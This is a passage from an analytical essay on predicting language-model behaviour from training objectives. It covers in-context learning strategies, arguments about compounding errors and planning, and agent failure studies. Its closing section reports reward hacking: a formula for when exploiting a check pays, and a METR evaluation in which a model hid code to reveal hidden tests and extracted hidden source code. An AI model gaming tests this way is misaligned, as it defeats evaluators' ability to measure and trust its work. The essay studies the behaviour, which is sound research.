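Resource-rational analysis, which Falk Lieder and Griffiths set out in 2020, tries to repair the ideal by counting the cost of thinking. The best procedure *h* is the one that maximizes

$$E[\text{benefit of } h] - \text{cost of } h.$$

Suppose a diner can work out a tip exactly in 20 seconds, or round the numbers in 3 seconds and be off by 30 cents. If a second of effort is worth 2 cents, calculating exactly costs 40 cents and rounding costs 36, including the error, so a rational diner rounds and accepts the error. If a second is worth 1 cent, calculating exactly costs 20 cents and rounding costs 33, so a rational diner calculates. Ku and colleagues describe the approach as using a system's departures from the ideal as clues to the mechanisms that cause them.

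A language model has limits, such as a fixed number of parameters and few training examples of rot-12. Using capacity to decode rot-12 might raise its loss on ordinary text by more than it lowered its loss on rot-12. If so, the best solution available to the model decodes rot-12 poorly, and we no longer have to treat the error as a departure from the optimum.

This repair relies on trade-offs, a practice Gould and Lewontin criticized. In the example of the tip, a researcher who watches the diner and then chooses how much a second is worth can call either choice rational. The analysis is informative only if the researcher measures such values separately or explains many results with a few fixed numbers.

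### Remembering urns or counting balls

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) takes the second approach with small transformers. It studies in-context learning, in which a model adapts its predictions to the text it is given. In the simplest setting, each training sequence is a series of balls drawn from one of a fixed set of urns, each with its own mix of colors. The network has to predict the color of the next ball.

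There are two sensible ways to do this. A memorizing predictor knows all the training urns, works out which ones could have produced the sequence, and averages their predictions. A generalizing predictor assumes that any mix of colors is possible and relies on the counts. After *n* balls, of which *n*ₖ have color *k*, it gives that color a probability of (*n*ₖ + 1)/(*n* + *m*), where *m* is the number of colors. (The formula printed in the paper divides by the length of the sequence alone, which would make the probabilities add up to more than 1.)

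Suppose there are two training urns, one with 90% red balls and the other with 20%, and the rest of the balls in each are blue. After red, red, blue, the first urn has a posterior probability of 0.081/(0.081 + 0.032), or 72%. The memorizing predictor gives red a probability of 0.72 × 0.9 + 0.28 × 0.2, or about 0.70, and the generalizing predictor gives it 3/5. Suppose instead that the balls come from a new urn that is half red. After 50 red and 50 blue balls, the generalizing predictor gives red a probability of 50%, but the memorizing predictor gives it 20% because nearly all of its posterior probability is on the second training urn.

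The other two settings have the same structure.

| Setting | What the sequence contains | Memorizing predictor | Generalizing predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balls and urns | Draws from one urn | Identifies the urn among those seen in training | Counts the colors so far |
| Linear regression | Inputs and noisy outputs of one linear rule | Averages the rules seen in training, weighted by how well they fit | Fits a new rule to the examples |
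| Classification | Noisy items with labels, then an item to label | Recalls the item's label from training and ignores the sequence | Copies the label of the most similar item in the sequence |

An ideal predictor of the training sequences would always memorize, because only the training urns occur and memorizing almost always gives the lower loss. But earlier experiments had shown that real networks often generalize when there are many training tasks, and that with a moderate number they generalize at first and then drift toward memorizing as training continues. Wurgaft and colleagues found both patterns in all three settings.

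### Loss against complexity

To explain this, they treat training as a process of weighing evidence for the two predictors. The logarithm of the odds in favor of memorizing is

$$\eta = \underbrace{\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L}_{\text{evidence from training}} \; - \; \underbrace{\ln 2\,\left(K_M^{\beta} - K_G^{\beta}\right)}_{\text{penalty for complexity}}.$$

*N* is the number of training steps, and Δ*L* is how much lower the memorizing predictor's average loss is on the training sequences. An ideal Bayesian would use every example in full, but a network's loss falls more and more slowly, roughly as a power of the amount of training, so *N* steps count as only γ*N*^(1−α) steps of evidence.

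*K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that implements each predictor. Nobody can compute this exactly, so the researchers wrote each predictor in Python, compressed the code and any data it needed with four standard programs, and took the smallest result. The memorizing predictor's program must store a table of urns, so it gets longer as the number of urns grows. In the theory behind this measure, each extra bit halves a program's prior probability. The exponent β adjusts how heavily networks penalize complexity, and without it the penalty was much too severe.

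The network's prediction should then blend the two predictors, with a weight of 1/(1 + e^(−η)) on memorizing. The table uses invented numbers, with γ = 1, α = 0.5 and Δ*L* = 0.01.

| Training steps | Evidence | Weight on memorizing, penalty 5 | Weight on memorizing, penalty 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 1.8% | 0.01% |
| 250,000 | 5 | 50% | 0.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 99.3% | 50% |

Early in training, the penalty dominates and favors the simpler predictor, but the evidence later outweighs the penalty. Doubling the penalty here quadruples the time to this crossover, because the evidence grows only as the square root of *N*.

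### How well three numbers did

The parameters α, β and γ were fitted to the networks' next-token predictions. Every fit covered eleven training runs, each with between 4 and 4,096 tasks, at many points during training. It used 80% of these conditions and kept 20% for checking. The procedure was repeated for 72 combinations of setting, sequence length, task dimension and network width. An earlier method that also blended predictors needed a separate weight for every condition, which would have meant more than 900 weights in many of these cases.

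| Setting | Match with the network's predictions | Correlation between the predicted weight and the network's position between the two predictors |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.97 (R², the share of variance explained) | 0.99 |
| Classification | 0.92 (agreement) | 0.98 |
| Balls and urns | 0.97 (rank correlation) | 0.99 |

This success is much more precise than any in the matched-pair tests, and a bad fit could have counted against the account. Removing any one of the three parameters made the account worse. However, the held-out conditions came from the same grid as the fitted ones, so they were an easier test than a new kind of network would have been.

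Wurgaft and colleagues also drew new predictions from the formula. The most informative is the step at which a network should switch from generalizing to memorizing, found by setting η to zero. This step should increase faster than linearly with the number of tasks. To test this, they trained networks on 256 urns for 2 million steps and on 512 urns for 10 million, compared with 100,000 steps for smaller numbers of urns. The networks switched when predicted, except at the last two points, which were off because the networks moved toward memorizing more slowly than the formula implies.

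Another prediction contradicted Raventós and colleagues, who had concluded that with enough tasks a network only gets closer to the generalizing predictor as training continues. Under the formula, it should also move slowly toward memorizing, and the networks did. A third prediction, that behavior changes fastest near the crossover, is weaker evidence for the formula. The researchers measured the change from S-shaped curves they had already fitted to the data, and such curves are always steepest near the middle.

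The account does not apply at the very start of training, and the researchers used a rule of thumb to choose the point where it begins to apply. In three classification conditions, networks memorized small numbers of items more readily than the compressed file sizes implied, so the researchers multiplied the size of the generalizing program by five to recover a good fit. Bowers and Davis warned about this kind of adjustment, although the researchers report it openly and it affects only those three conditions. Networks trained at a constant learning rate also stopped short of full memorization, which the formula does not allow. Lowering the rate during training helped, but in one case it worked with 500 warm-up steps but not with 5,000.

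### From urns to web text

These networks represented each token with only 64 numbers, and the researchers wrote the process that generated the training data. They could therefore program both predictors, compress them and compute Δ*L*. For web text, nobody can write down the generalizing predictor or list the tasks that a memorizing predictor would store. Even for simple sequences in which each item depends on the one before, researchers in an earlier study needed four predictors to describe what networks did.

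The experiments also leave out task frequency, the feature that matters most for ciphers, because every task in a training set was equally common. Rot-13 and rot-12 differ in how often they occur, and the formula has no term for that. The formula also treats errors differently from McCoy and colleagues. It assumes that the network carries out both predictors exactly and errs only by blending them in the wrong proportion, whereas GPT-4 seems to have the right rule but apply it unreliably when it turns "chanted" into "changed". The close fit therefore shows that researchers can correctly predict the consequences of limits they specify in advance, but it does not confirm the kind of noise that McCoy and colleagues assume.

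Wurgaft and colleagues also fitted the formula only to sequences from the training tasks and left its extension to new tasks for later work, though users of a deployed model often care most about how it handles unfamiliar tasks.

Some of the tendencies may carry over, such as a preference for simple solutions early in training and for general rules when tasks are varied, but others may not. For example, wider networks memorized more in these experiments, which hurt them on new urns, but among the large models that decoded ciphers, the more capable ones seemed to generalize better across shifts. Wurgaft and colleagues expect that being able to adopt a more complex solution is usually an advantage in realistic training.

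Shift ciphers would make a good intermediate test. A researcher could train small networks on text with a known share of each shift, and write one program that stores a separate table for every shift and another that applies a single rule to all of them. They could then vary how common each shift is and measure how often the network gets single letters wrong. There are at most 25 shifts to learn, so the experiment would fall in the range where Wurgaft's networks memorized almost from the start, which may partly explain why GPT-4 did well on three shifts and badly on the rest.

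## Whether the objective limits what a model can do

McCoy and colleagues use the training objective to predict which tasks will be harder for a language model. Some critics use it to argue that a language model cannot do some things at all, such as write a long answer without going wrong or plan a line before starting it. This conclusion is stronger, so it needs more support.

### Errors that add up

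The best-known argument of this kind comes from Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was Meta's chief AI scientist when he explained it in 2024, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. Every token that a model produces, he said, has some chance of taking the response outside the set of reasonable answers. If that chance is *e* for every token and the errors are independent, a response of *n* tokens stays correct with probability

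$$(1-e)^n.$$

If each token independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that a whole response is correct is 37% for 100 tokens and about 0.004% for 1,000. Halving the error rate only doubles the length at which a response has an even chance of being correct, from about 69 tokens to 138.

The formula does not include the training objective. It would apply equally to a person who wrote one word at a time and could not cross anything out. It limits what models can do only if something stops *e* from falling. If half of a model's 10,000-token responses were correct, the formula would put *e* at about 0.007%, but we could not use it to determine whether a better model could halve that.

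LeCun called independence "a very strong assumption". The formula also assumes that a response never recovers from an error. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) makes this explicit by measuring the distance between a response and a reference answer and assuming that extra tokens never reduce it. This is true if distance is the number of mismatched tokens, but it can fail if only the final answer matters. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) similarly claims that a model cannot roll back an early error by itself. The wrong token stays in the text, but the model can write that it was wrong and continue from there.

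*Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) found that accumulated errors in earlier models grew with the square of a text's length, as theory predicted for a model that takes its own mistakes as input. In *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, Miranda (2026) accepts the argument's algebra but asks whether its assumptions still fit trained systems that can check their work.

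We can see how much depends on recovery by adding it to the formula. Suppose a response that has gone wrong gets back on track with probability *r* at each token. The probability that it is on track after *n* tokens is then

$$\frac{r}{r+e} + \frac{e}{r+e}(1-e-r)^n.$$

The table keeps *e* at 1%.

| Chance of recovering at each token | On track after 100 tokens | On track after 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
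| 0 | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 39% | 9% |
| 1% | 57% | 50% |
| 5% | 83% | 83% |

If a model can sometimes recover from its errors, its reliability levels off instead of falling to zero. Models do sometimes recover. In rot-13, for example, GPT-4 turned wrong letters into the right common word. Revision can also go wrong, as when reasoning models treated correct decodings of nonsense words as possible errors.

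Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, question the assumption that every token has the same error rate. They cite a measurement that only about 9% of the tokens in natural text depend much on distant context, and suggest that these key tokens have a high error rate while the rest have a very low one. If the rates are 1% and 0.01%, a 1,000-token response with 90 key tokens is correct with probability 0.99⁹⁰ × 0.9999⁹¹⁰, or 37%, compared with 0.004% if every token had a 1% error rate.

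They also claim that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text and may stop growing, which would make long responses much more reliable. The evidence for this is weaker. If 9% of tokens are instead key at every length, a 10,000-token response has 900 key tokens, and its chance of being correct is again about 0.005%. They acknowledge that nobody has measured the number of key tokens and both error rates on the same benchmark.

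They also point out that taking the most common of several answers raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 17.9 points. This result is compatible with errors that compound uniformly, although they consider it incompatible. If every attempt followed LeCun's formula, the correct attempts would still agree while the wrong ones gave different answers, so taking the most common answer would still help.

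Next-token training discourages some drift away from real text. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) shows that if a test can distinguish a model's next *k* tokens from real text, there is a way to lower the model's next-token loss. A simpler bound uses the divergence between real and generated passages, which is the sum of the average divergences at each token. The probability of any event can differ between the two by at most the square root of half that sum. If the divergence is 0.0001 nats per token, a 100-token passage has a divergence of 0.01 nats, and the bound is about 7 percentage points. So if 2% of real passages of that length contain an error, at most about 9% of the model's do. For 10,000 tokens the bound is about 71 points, which is too loose to be useful.

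### Choosing the rhyme first

In the same interview, LeCun said that a language model produces one token after another "without planning the answer". But a model can plan ahead while writing one token at a time, and training on next-token prediction encourages it to do so.

A predictor can lower its loss on earlier words by guessing how a writer plans to end a line. For example, a poet whose couplet begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" may choose to end the second line with "rabbit" and pick the earlier words to suit. Suppose the second line begins "His hunger was like a", and a predictor assigns a 60% chance that the poet is heading for "rabbit". If "starving" has a 10% chance of coming next in that case and a 1% chance otherwise, its total probability is 6.4%. When "starving" does come next, the loss is 2.7 nats, compared with 4.6 for a predictor that ignored the rhyme and gave the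 word 1%.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for such plans in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. Their method, circuit tracing, replaces parts of the network with a substitute that breaks its activity into features. Most features are inactive at any moment, and each tends to respond to one concept. A reader's review of the paper describes features for "rabbit" and "habit" that were active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line, which it ended with "a starving rabbit".

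Finding a representation of a future word inside a network is not enough to show planning, since even a model that always wrote 0, 2, 4, 6 would contain enough information to predict its later output. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* therefore requires that the representation cause the model to write both the later word and a context that leads up to it. For example, a model may already represent "Austin" when it reads "The capital of Texas", but it doesn't need that representation to write "is". The Haiku experiment meets both conditions, because changing the planned word's representation changed the last word and the words before it.

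This result refutes the claim that a model generating one token at a time can't plan. It does not show how often models plan. The features also describe the network only as well as the substitute model matches it. Haiku had also gone through later training, so the result does not show that next-token prediction alone produced the ability.

Tests on open models give mixed evidence that models plan ahead. In the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to anticipate "accountant" to write "an". *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* found features for such words in Alibaba's Qwen3 models. Turning these features off made successful models worse at choosing "an", and amplifying them fivefold helped models that had failed. The features had almost no effect on the choice of "a", which models favor anyway. In couplets, the larger models rhymed more than half of the time, but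 even they seldom shaped the line around the rhyme in advance.

*Where's the Plan?* (2026) found that rhyme information could be read from the line break in the largest Qwen3 and Llama 3 models it tested, but found no clear sign of it in the smaller ones. *What's the plan?* (2026), which used different measures, found signs of planning even in its smallest models, and more in larger and instruction-tuned ones. The results probably differ largely because the studies count different things as a plan. Next-token training does not guarantee planning, since models never learned the one step in the path-finding puzzle that required looking ahead.

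### What "just a next-token predictor" leaves out

Many arguments that the training objective limits a model's abilities rest only on a description of the model, such as "it only predicts the next token, so it cannot reason." Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part I*, call this the Redescription Fallacy. The same reasoning would imply that a piano cannot produce harmony because it is only a collection of hammers striking strings, or that a brain cannot produce thought because its activity is only neurons firing. Such an argument needs evidence that a system of that kind cannot have the ability in question.

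*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* adds that redescribing a model cannot settle what causes its behavior. It recommends experiments that change a network's internal activity, as the rhyme study did. By the same reasoning, refuting an argument that a model lacks an ability does not show that the model has it.

In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) argue that "next-token predictor" is the wrong description of a language model. They say the most basic description would be "number cruncher", and that we call a model a next-token predictor because developers adjusted its numbers toward that goal. Developers then adjust it further to answer questions and give advice, so by the same reasoning it becomes a question answerer. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy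 once its maker started adding colors and molds. They contrast it with WD-40, which is popular as a lubricant but remains a product for displacing water because its maker has not reformulated the basic product for that use.

This argument is more useful for classifying models than for showing what they can do. It doesn't apply to base models, which have had no further training. More importantly, the researchers agree that WD-40 is a good lubricant, though lubricating is not its function. By the same reasoning, even if a model were just a next-token predictor, it might still be good at mathematics. The philosopher Murray Shanahan, whom they cite as an opponent, accepts that description but holds that next-token prediction is enough to solve reasoning problems the model has never seen.

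They also compare calling a model "just next-token prediction" to explaining evolution through genes alone, which leaves out how genes work together in an organism. They argue that next-token prediction does not explain why one model knows baseball and another knows baking. But the training text easily explains this, and teleological analysis always considers the text along with the objective.

In the Astral Codex Ten post *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Scott Alexander argues that people predict their next sensory input at the same level that a language model predicts tokens. If prediction ruled out reasoning, people could not reason either. Unlike the piano example, this argument depends on a contested theory of the brain.

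### When prediction is harder than writing

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, rejects another common argument, that a model trained on human text can be no more capable than the people who wrote it. He argues that predicting text can be harder than writing it. For example, a web page might list products of two primes, each followed by its factors. Someone writing the line "8,633, 89, 97" can choose 89 and 97 and multiply them, but a model that has read "8,633" must factor it to predict what follows. With primes hundreds of digits long, multiplying them is still easy, but no known method lets an ordinary computer factor the product in a reasonable time.

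Other text is similarly hard to predict. When a model predicts the results section of a scientific paper, it has to predict what the researchers had to run an experiment to learn. It also has only a fixed amount of computation per token to predict an essay that took days to write. To predict a writer's mistakes, it needs to know which mistakes that person makes, though the writer can make them without knowing this.

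Some readers objected to Yudkowsky's conclusion that the training task is "harder than being an actual human", arguing that being human is not one task with a fixed level of difficulty, and that little can be inferred from the lowest possible loss about the loss a particular network will reach. Even if these objections are right, the objective keeps rewarding better prediction after a model reaches human ability. It may reward some skills very weakly, though. Pages of factored numbers are rare, so learning to factor, like learning rot-12, would barely lower the average loss.

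### The case that limits remain

The list of primes also supports the view that the objective limits what a model can do. Generating a text one token at a time can in principle produce any distribution of texts, but the order matters when computation is limited. A model that must write the product before its factors may face a much harder problem than one that can choose the factors first.

LeCun makes a related argument that is better than the one about compounding errors. A model uses the same amount of computation on each token, whether the question is easy or impossible, so if it has to answer at once, it cannot work longer on a harder question. This limit explains why a network struggles to multiply a long list of +1s and −1s in a single step. It is much less restrictive for a model that writes a chain of thought, which can use more tokens on harder questions, as o1-preview did on rot-12.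 LeCun expected systems that plan their answers to have a very different design from autoregressive models, but o1-preview, which OpenAI released later that year, still wrote its reasoning one token at a time.

He also argues that text contains too little information about the physical world. By his estimate, a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, some 50 times as much as the text used to train a language model. Brown University (2026) reports that he still regards the language model approach as essentially a dead end. Even if he is right about text, the limit comes from the training data and not from the objective, because a model trained to fill in hidden words in the same text would have the same limit.

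Mohsin and colleagues blame the objective for weak reasoning because it rewards locally coherent text, whether or not the conclusions follow. But they say their proofs that hallucination is inevitable hold for any architecture or training procedure. If so, that limit cannot be a consequence of next-token prediction.

The most defensible argument that the objective limits a model is about what the objective is likely to teach a particular network. The signal for a rare skill may be too weak, or a shortcut may remove most of the loss before the network learns the proper method. Researchers can test such claims, which can stop being true when the training or the prompt changes. For example, training on reversed routes overcame the shortcut in the path-finding puzzle.

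### Harder, not impossible

None of these objections refutes McCoy and colleagues' predictions, which compare a model's accuracy on two tasks. A single success on the harder task doesn't show that the model is equally accurate on both. Recovering from errors can raise accuracy on both tasks without closing the gap. Yudkowsky's argument is also compatible with the predictions, because a model could decode rot-13 better than any person and still be worse at rot-12 than at rot-13.

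The comparisons also avoid the Redescription Fallacy because the researchers add assumptions about the training text and noisy learning, then test the result, rather than going straight from a description to a conclusion. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Kelly rightly says that the objective constrains a model without describing it, much as "gravity acting on water" does not explain the shape of a river. But he overlooks the added assumptions when he says that the failures McCoy and colleagues found follow directly from the objective. An ideal predictor with the same objective would decode every cipher perfectly.

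## How well the method anticipates failures in deployed models

Someone about to deploy a language model wants to know where it will fail on a particular task and how much to spend on preventing those failures. We can adapt the steps of teleological analysis for this purpose.

### A procedure for one job

1. Estimate how common the task is in ordinary text. A search of a public collection such as C4 for phrases that describe the task gives a rough figure, so only large differences matter.
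2. Ask whether a correct answer could be improbable text, such as a name that looks like a typing error.
3. Build a matched pair by taking real cases and changing only the suspect feature.
4. Compare accuracy on the two versions, and the number of tokens used if the model writes a chain of thought. Read the wrong answers to see whether they lean toward common text.
5. Decide whether to hand a step to a program, have people check certain cases, or leave things as they are.

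In a hypothetical example, a county archive wants a model to read scans of 100,000 typed birth records and fill in a database. Each date should be written as a year and a day number, so that March 3, 1921, becomes 1921-062.

Copying names and dates from a form is common, but writing dates as day numbers is rare. Before testing anything, the archive can avoid the rare task by asking the model for the ordinary date and converting it with a short program.

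Names are more likely to cause trouble. Some children were registered as "Micheal", and the archive needs that spelling, but "Michael" is far more common. To measure the effect, the staff print 200 records with ordinary names, reprint them with one name in each changed to a rare spelling, and scan both sets the same way.

| | Ordinary names | One rare spelling |
|---|---|---|
| Records copied correctly in the test | 199 of 200 | 188 of 200 |
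| Records of this kind in the archive | 97,000 | 3,000 |
| Expected errors in the archive | 485 | 180 |

The gap of 5.5 percentage points is about three times its standard error, so it is probably real. If most of the 12 wrong entries contain the common spelling, the model's tendency to produce ordinary text is a better explanation than poor scans.

Rare spellings occur in 3% of the records but cause 27% of the expected errors. If it costs 10 cents to check a record and $5 to correct an error later, checking pays when the chance of an error is above 2%. The archive should therefore check the 3,000 records with rare spellings and leave the rest. An ordinary test on 200 random records would probably have missed the problem, because it would have included only about six rare spellings, and the model had a 69% chance of copying all six correctly.

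The staff still have to find those 3,000 records, and searching the finished database won't reveal them because a wrongly corrected name looks normal. They could run a character-recognition program that uses no language model and check the records where its output differs from the model's. A second language model would be a weaker check because it would probably favor the same common spellings. If the records were already digital text, the model could identify the right field and a program could copy it.

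There is some evidence that having a model retype text is risky. In Roig's *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025), DeepSeek V3.1 had to use a tool to read two lines from a file and write them to another file. In 3 of 30 runs it dropped the periods at the ends of the lines, although the tool had returned them. It made no errors in 30 runs of a harder version with seven lines, so the difference between the versions could be chance. The model may have left out the periods because short values in data files often don't end with one.

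### Failures in 900 agent runs

The copying task was one of ten that Roig used to study agents, which are models that use tools to carry out a job in several steps. Roig read records of 900 runs, 30 for each combination of task and model. The models were IBM's Granite 4 Small, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3.1, all from 2025 and run without a long chain of thought. They had to create files, extract lines of text, analyze spreadsheets and query databases in at most 20 steps per run. Roig sorted the failures into four types.

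| Failure type | Example | Would we have predicted it from next-token training? |
|---|---|---|
| Acting before looking at the data | Querying a table called "orders" when its name was "enterprise_orders" | Yes, including the kind of wrong name |
| Replacing something that is missing | Using a similar company's figures when the requested company was not in the database | Partly |
| Using irrelevant data | Multiplying a product's price by an order amount that was already the revenue | Plausibly, but only in hindsight |
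| Breaking down under load | Malformed tool requests, endless repetition | Perhaps the repetition, but not the malformed requests |

The first type of failure fits the method best because a page about databases usually shows a query without the author's earlier inspection of the tables, and "orders" is a very common table name. Granite always guessed names first in the database tasks and succeeded in 13 of 30 runs on the simplest one. When prompted to inspect the database's structure first, it succeeded in all 30. Granite also estimated spreadsheet totals by reading the numbers instead of running code, and in one run it gave 305,460 for a total of about 920,968. Like a base model's invented birthdays, the answer was a plausible kind of number with no real basis.

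Roig proposes next-token explanations for two more specific mistakes. Granite sometimes tried to run a nonexistent program called "analyze.py", which might be a natural continuation of the conversation, though Roig notes that it may simply have picked the wrong tool. When the task asked for orders above an amount such as 24,734, Granite and Maverick sometimes compared this figure with the order's ID number instead of its value, perhaps because database tutorials rarely use such uneven sums. A matched pair of questions, identical except that one uses 24,734 and the other 25,000, could test this.

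Pretraining partly explains the second type of failure, because a table of company figures rarely contains the answer "this company does not exist". Roig blames later training that rewards helpfulness. That explanation better accounts for why DeepSeek often wrote explicitly that it was substituting another company. In eight sets of 30 runs, DeepSeek averaged 52.9% on this task. It averaged 87.5% when prompted to examine the database first and to answer 0 for a missing company. Because the prompt gave both instructions together, we can't tell how much each one helped.

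The third type of mistake caused all ten of DeepSeek's failures in 30 runs on one task, and the other two models made it too. We could reasonably argue that textbook exercises usually supply only the data they need, so models learn to use whatever they are given. Price times quantity is also the usual formula for revenue. But we could have explained the results equally well if the models had ignored relevant tables.

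The method mostly can't anticipate the fourth type of failure. Text that has repeated itself several times is likely to keep repeating, which may have contributed to Maverick's loops. These occurred in 14 of its 28 failures on the hardest spreadsheet task. But Granite's malformed requests often lacked a closing brace, a highly predictable character that next-token training should make a model good at supplying.

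The largest difference in Roig's results comes from later training. Across all 19 tasks, DeepSeek V3 scored 59.4% and DeepSeek V3.1, which has the same architecture, scored 92.2%. Roig credits reinforcement learning aimed at agent work, but acknowledges that developers' secrecy makes it impossible to trace a behavior to a specific training method. In 27 of 30 runs on one database task, V3.1 checked which region codes existed before using one. Someone who considered only the pretraining objective would have expected both versions to guess.

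Many failures in deployed systems originate outside the model. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) lists fifteen failures gathered from earlier research. By my count, we would expect about four of them from next-token training: false facts, poor answers in unfamiliar fields, settling on one reading of an ambiguous request, and calls to tools that sound real but don't exist. Others include an outside service changing its data format, early instructions no longer fitting in the model's input, and a switch to a cheaper model to save money. Overconfidence is also on the list, but pretraining should work against it, since base models tend to be well calibrated. The list doesn't include how often each failure occurs, so we can't use four out of fifteen to estimate the share of real failures that the method covers.

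### What people expect

Most people who use a language model infer what it can do from its answers to a few questions, not from an analysis of its training. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) measured these inferences in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Each participant estimated the chance that a model would answer a question correctly, saw how it answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. They collected 18,972 such judgments on questions from 79 benchmark tasks. They then trained BERT to predict when people would change their minds, and used it to estimate people's confidence in eight models.

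To score these expectations, let *y* be 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and let *b* be a person's confidence that it will. The score for one question is

$$y\,b + \alpha\,(1-y)(1-b),$$

which the researchers divide by the highest possible total so that the average is between 0 and 1. The weight α is the importance of doubting wrong answers. It corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when their confidence is at least α/(1 + α), so a user who insists on 99% has an α of 99.

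| Model | Relies on the model at 50% confidence | At 90% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models at 50% and the worst at 99%. Vafa and his coauthors conclude that more capable models can do worse in high-stakes uses because people trust them too widely. The evidence that GPT-4 is worst at 99% is thin. The score there is almost entirely people's average doubt about the questions that a model got wrong, so GPT-4's 0.379 means that people were about 62% confident in its wrong answers. They were about 61% confident in the wrong answers of Alpaca, a much weaker model. The more important result is that people were too confident in every model's mistakes.

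Reasoning from the training text might correct some of these expectations. For example, people who saw Llama 2 70B work out an economic quantity became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but it failed on a string of sums with negative numbers. A person who can do the economics can almost always do the sums. But the economics question resembles many textbook exercises, while that particular string of numbers probably never appeared in the model's training text.

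### Ratings of difficulty and fitted predictors

A tester could instead predict failures from how difficult people find each question. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, found that questions that are easy for people are also easier for models. But they also found that larger and more heavily tuned models still had no range of easy questions on which they could be trusted. Human difficulty ratings also would not distinguish rot-12 from rot-13.

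The most precise predictions come from fitting a statistical model to benchmark results. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) defined 18 scales for what a question demands, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of natural science. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on each scale, mostly from 0 to 5. The researchers added a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. For each of 15 language models, they then trained a predictor that uses these 19 numbers to estimate the model's chance of answering a question correctly.

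The measure of success was how often the predictor gave a higher chance of a correct answer to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Random guessing would score 0.5. Averaged over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones, the predictor that used the scales scored 0.84 on the kinds of questions used in fitting, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on entirely new benchmarks. A language model fine-tuned on the text of the questions to make the same predictions scored 0.84 and 0.79 in the first two settings, but its score fell much further in the third. It also needed 300 hours on a graphics processor for each model, while the predictor that used the scales needed four seconds on a laptop chip.

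The method also predicts how often a model will succeed at a given level of difficulty. The published version, *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (2026), gives the example of a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek. The model's ability on the three reasoning scales is between 4.2 and 4.5, meaning that it should get about half of the questions at those levels right. A typical GSM8K question requires a level of at most 2 on these scales, and the model scored 90.5% on GSM8K. Hard Olympiad problems require about 4 or 5, and it scored 13.3% on those.

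One of the 18 scales, atypicality, rates how unusual a question is. The researchers included it because a model may have seen similar questions in training, so the scale is close to measuring task and input probability. A deployer could use such ratings when searching a text collection is impractical. But no scale is designed to measure whether the correct answer is improbable text. A rot-13 message that decodes to "chanted" would probably get almost the same ratings as one that decodes to the more common word "changed", as would birth records for Michael and Micheal.

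These approaches complement each other. A fitted predictor gives a deployer the approximate failure rate on a kind of question, if somebody has run the model on a large set of rated questions. Teleological analysis suggests features that the scales omit, such as the probability of the correct answer. Adding that probability as a twentieth number and checking whether predictions on new benchmarks improve would be a good test of the analysis's value. I know of no study that has done this.

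### Predicting from the reward

The same method can be applied to the rewards used in later training. When a model is rewarded for work that passes an automatic check, the ideal solution is whatever passes most often. This is the same as doing the work well only if bad work can't pass. We should therefore expect some behavior aimed at passing the check, just as tests that give no credit for "I don't know" encourage guessing.

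We can also predict where it should appear. Suppose that an exploit, meaning a way to pass without doing the work, succeeds 80% of the time unless someone detects it, and that a detected exploit earns nothing. If *s* is the chance that honest work would pass and *d* is the chance of detection, the exploit earns more on average when

$$0.8\,(1-d) > s.$$

This requires a detection rate below 12.5% for an easy task with *s* at 70%, but only below 87.5% for a hard task with *s* at 10%. Exploits should therefore be most common on tasks that the model would otherwise fail.

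In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) introduced as the company's new flagship. The test had over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR reports a model's ability as a time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

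METR (2026) counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one case, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

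| How METR treats cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR considers none of them robust. Based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, METR judged that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models, which suggests that the 270-hour estimate mostly reflects exploits. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data on several of the most informative long tasks. That fits the prediction that exploits concentrate on hard tasks, although long tasks may also offer more opportunities to cheat.

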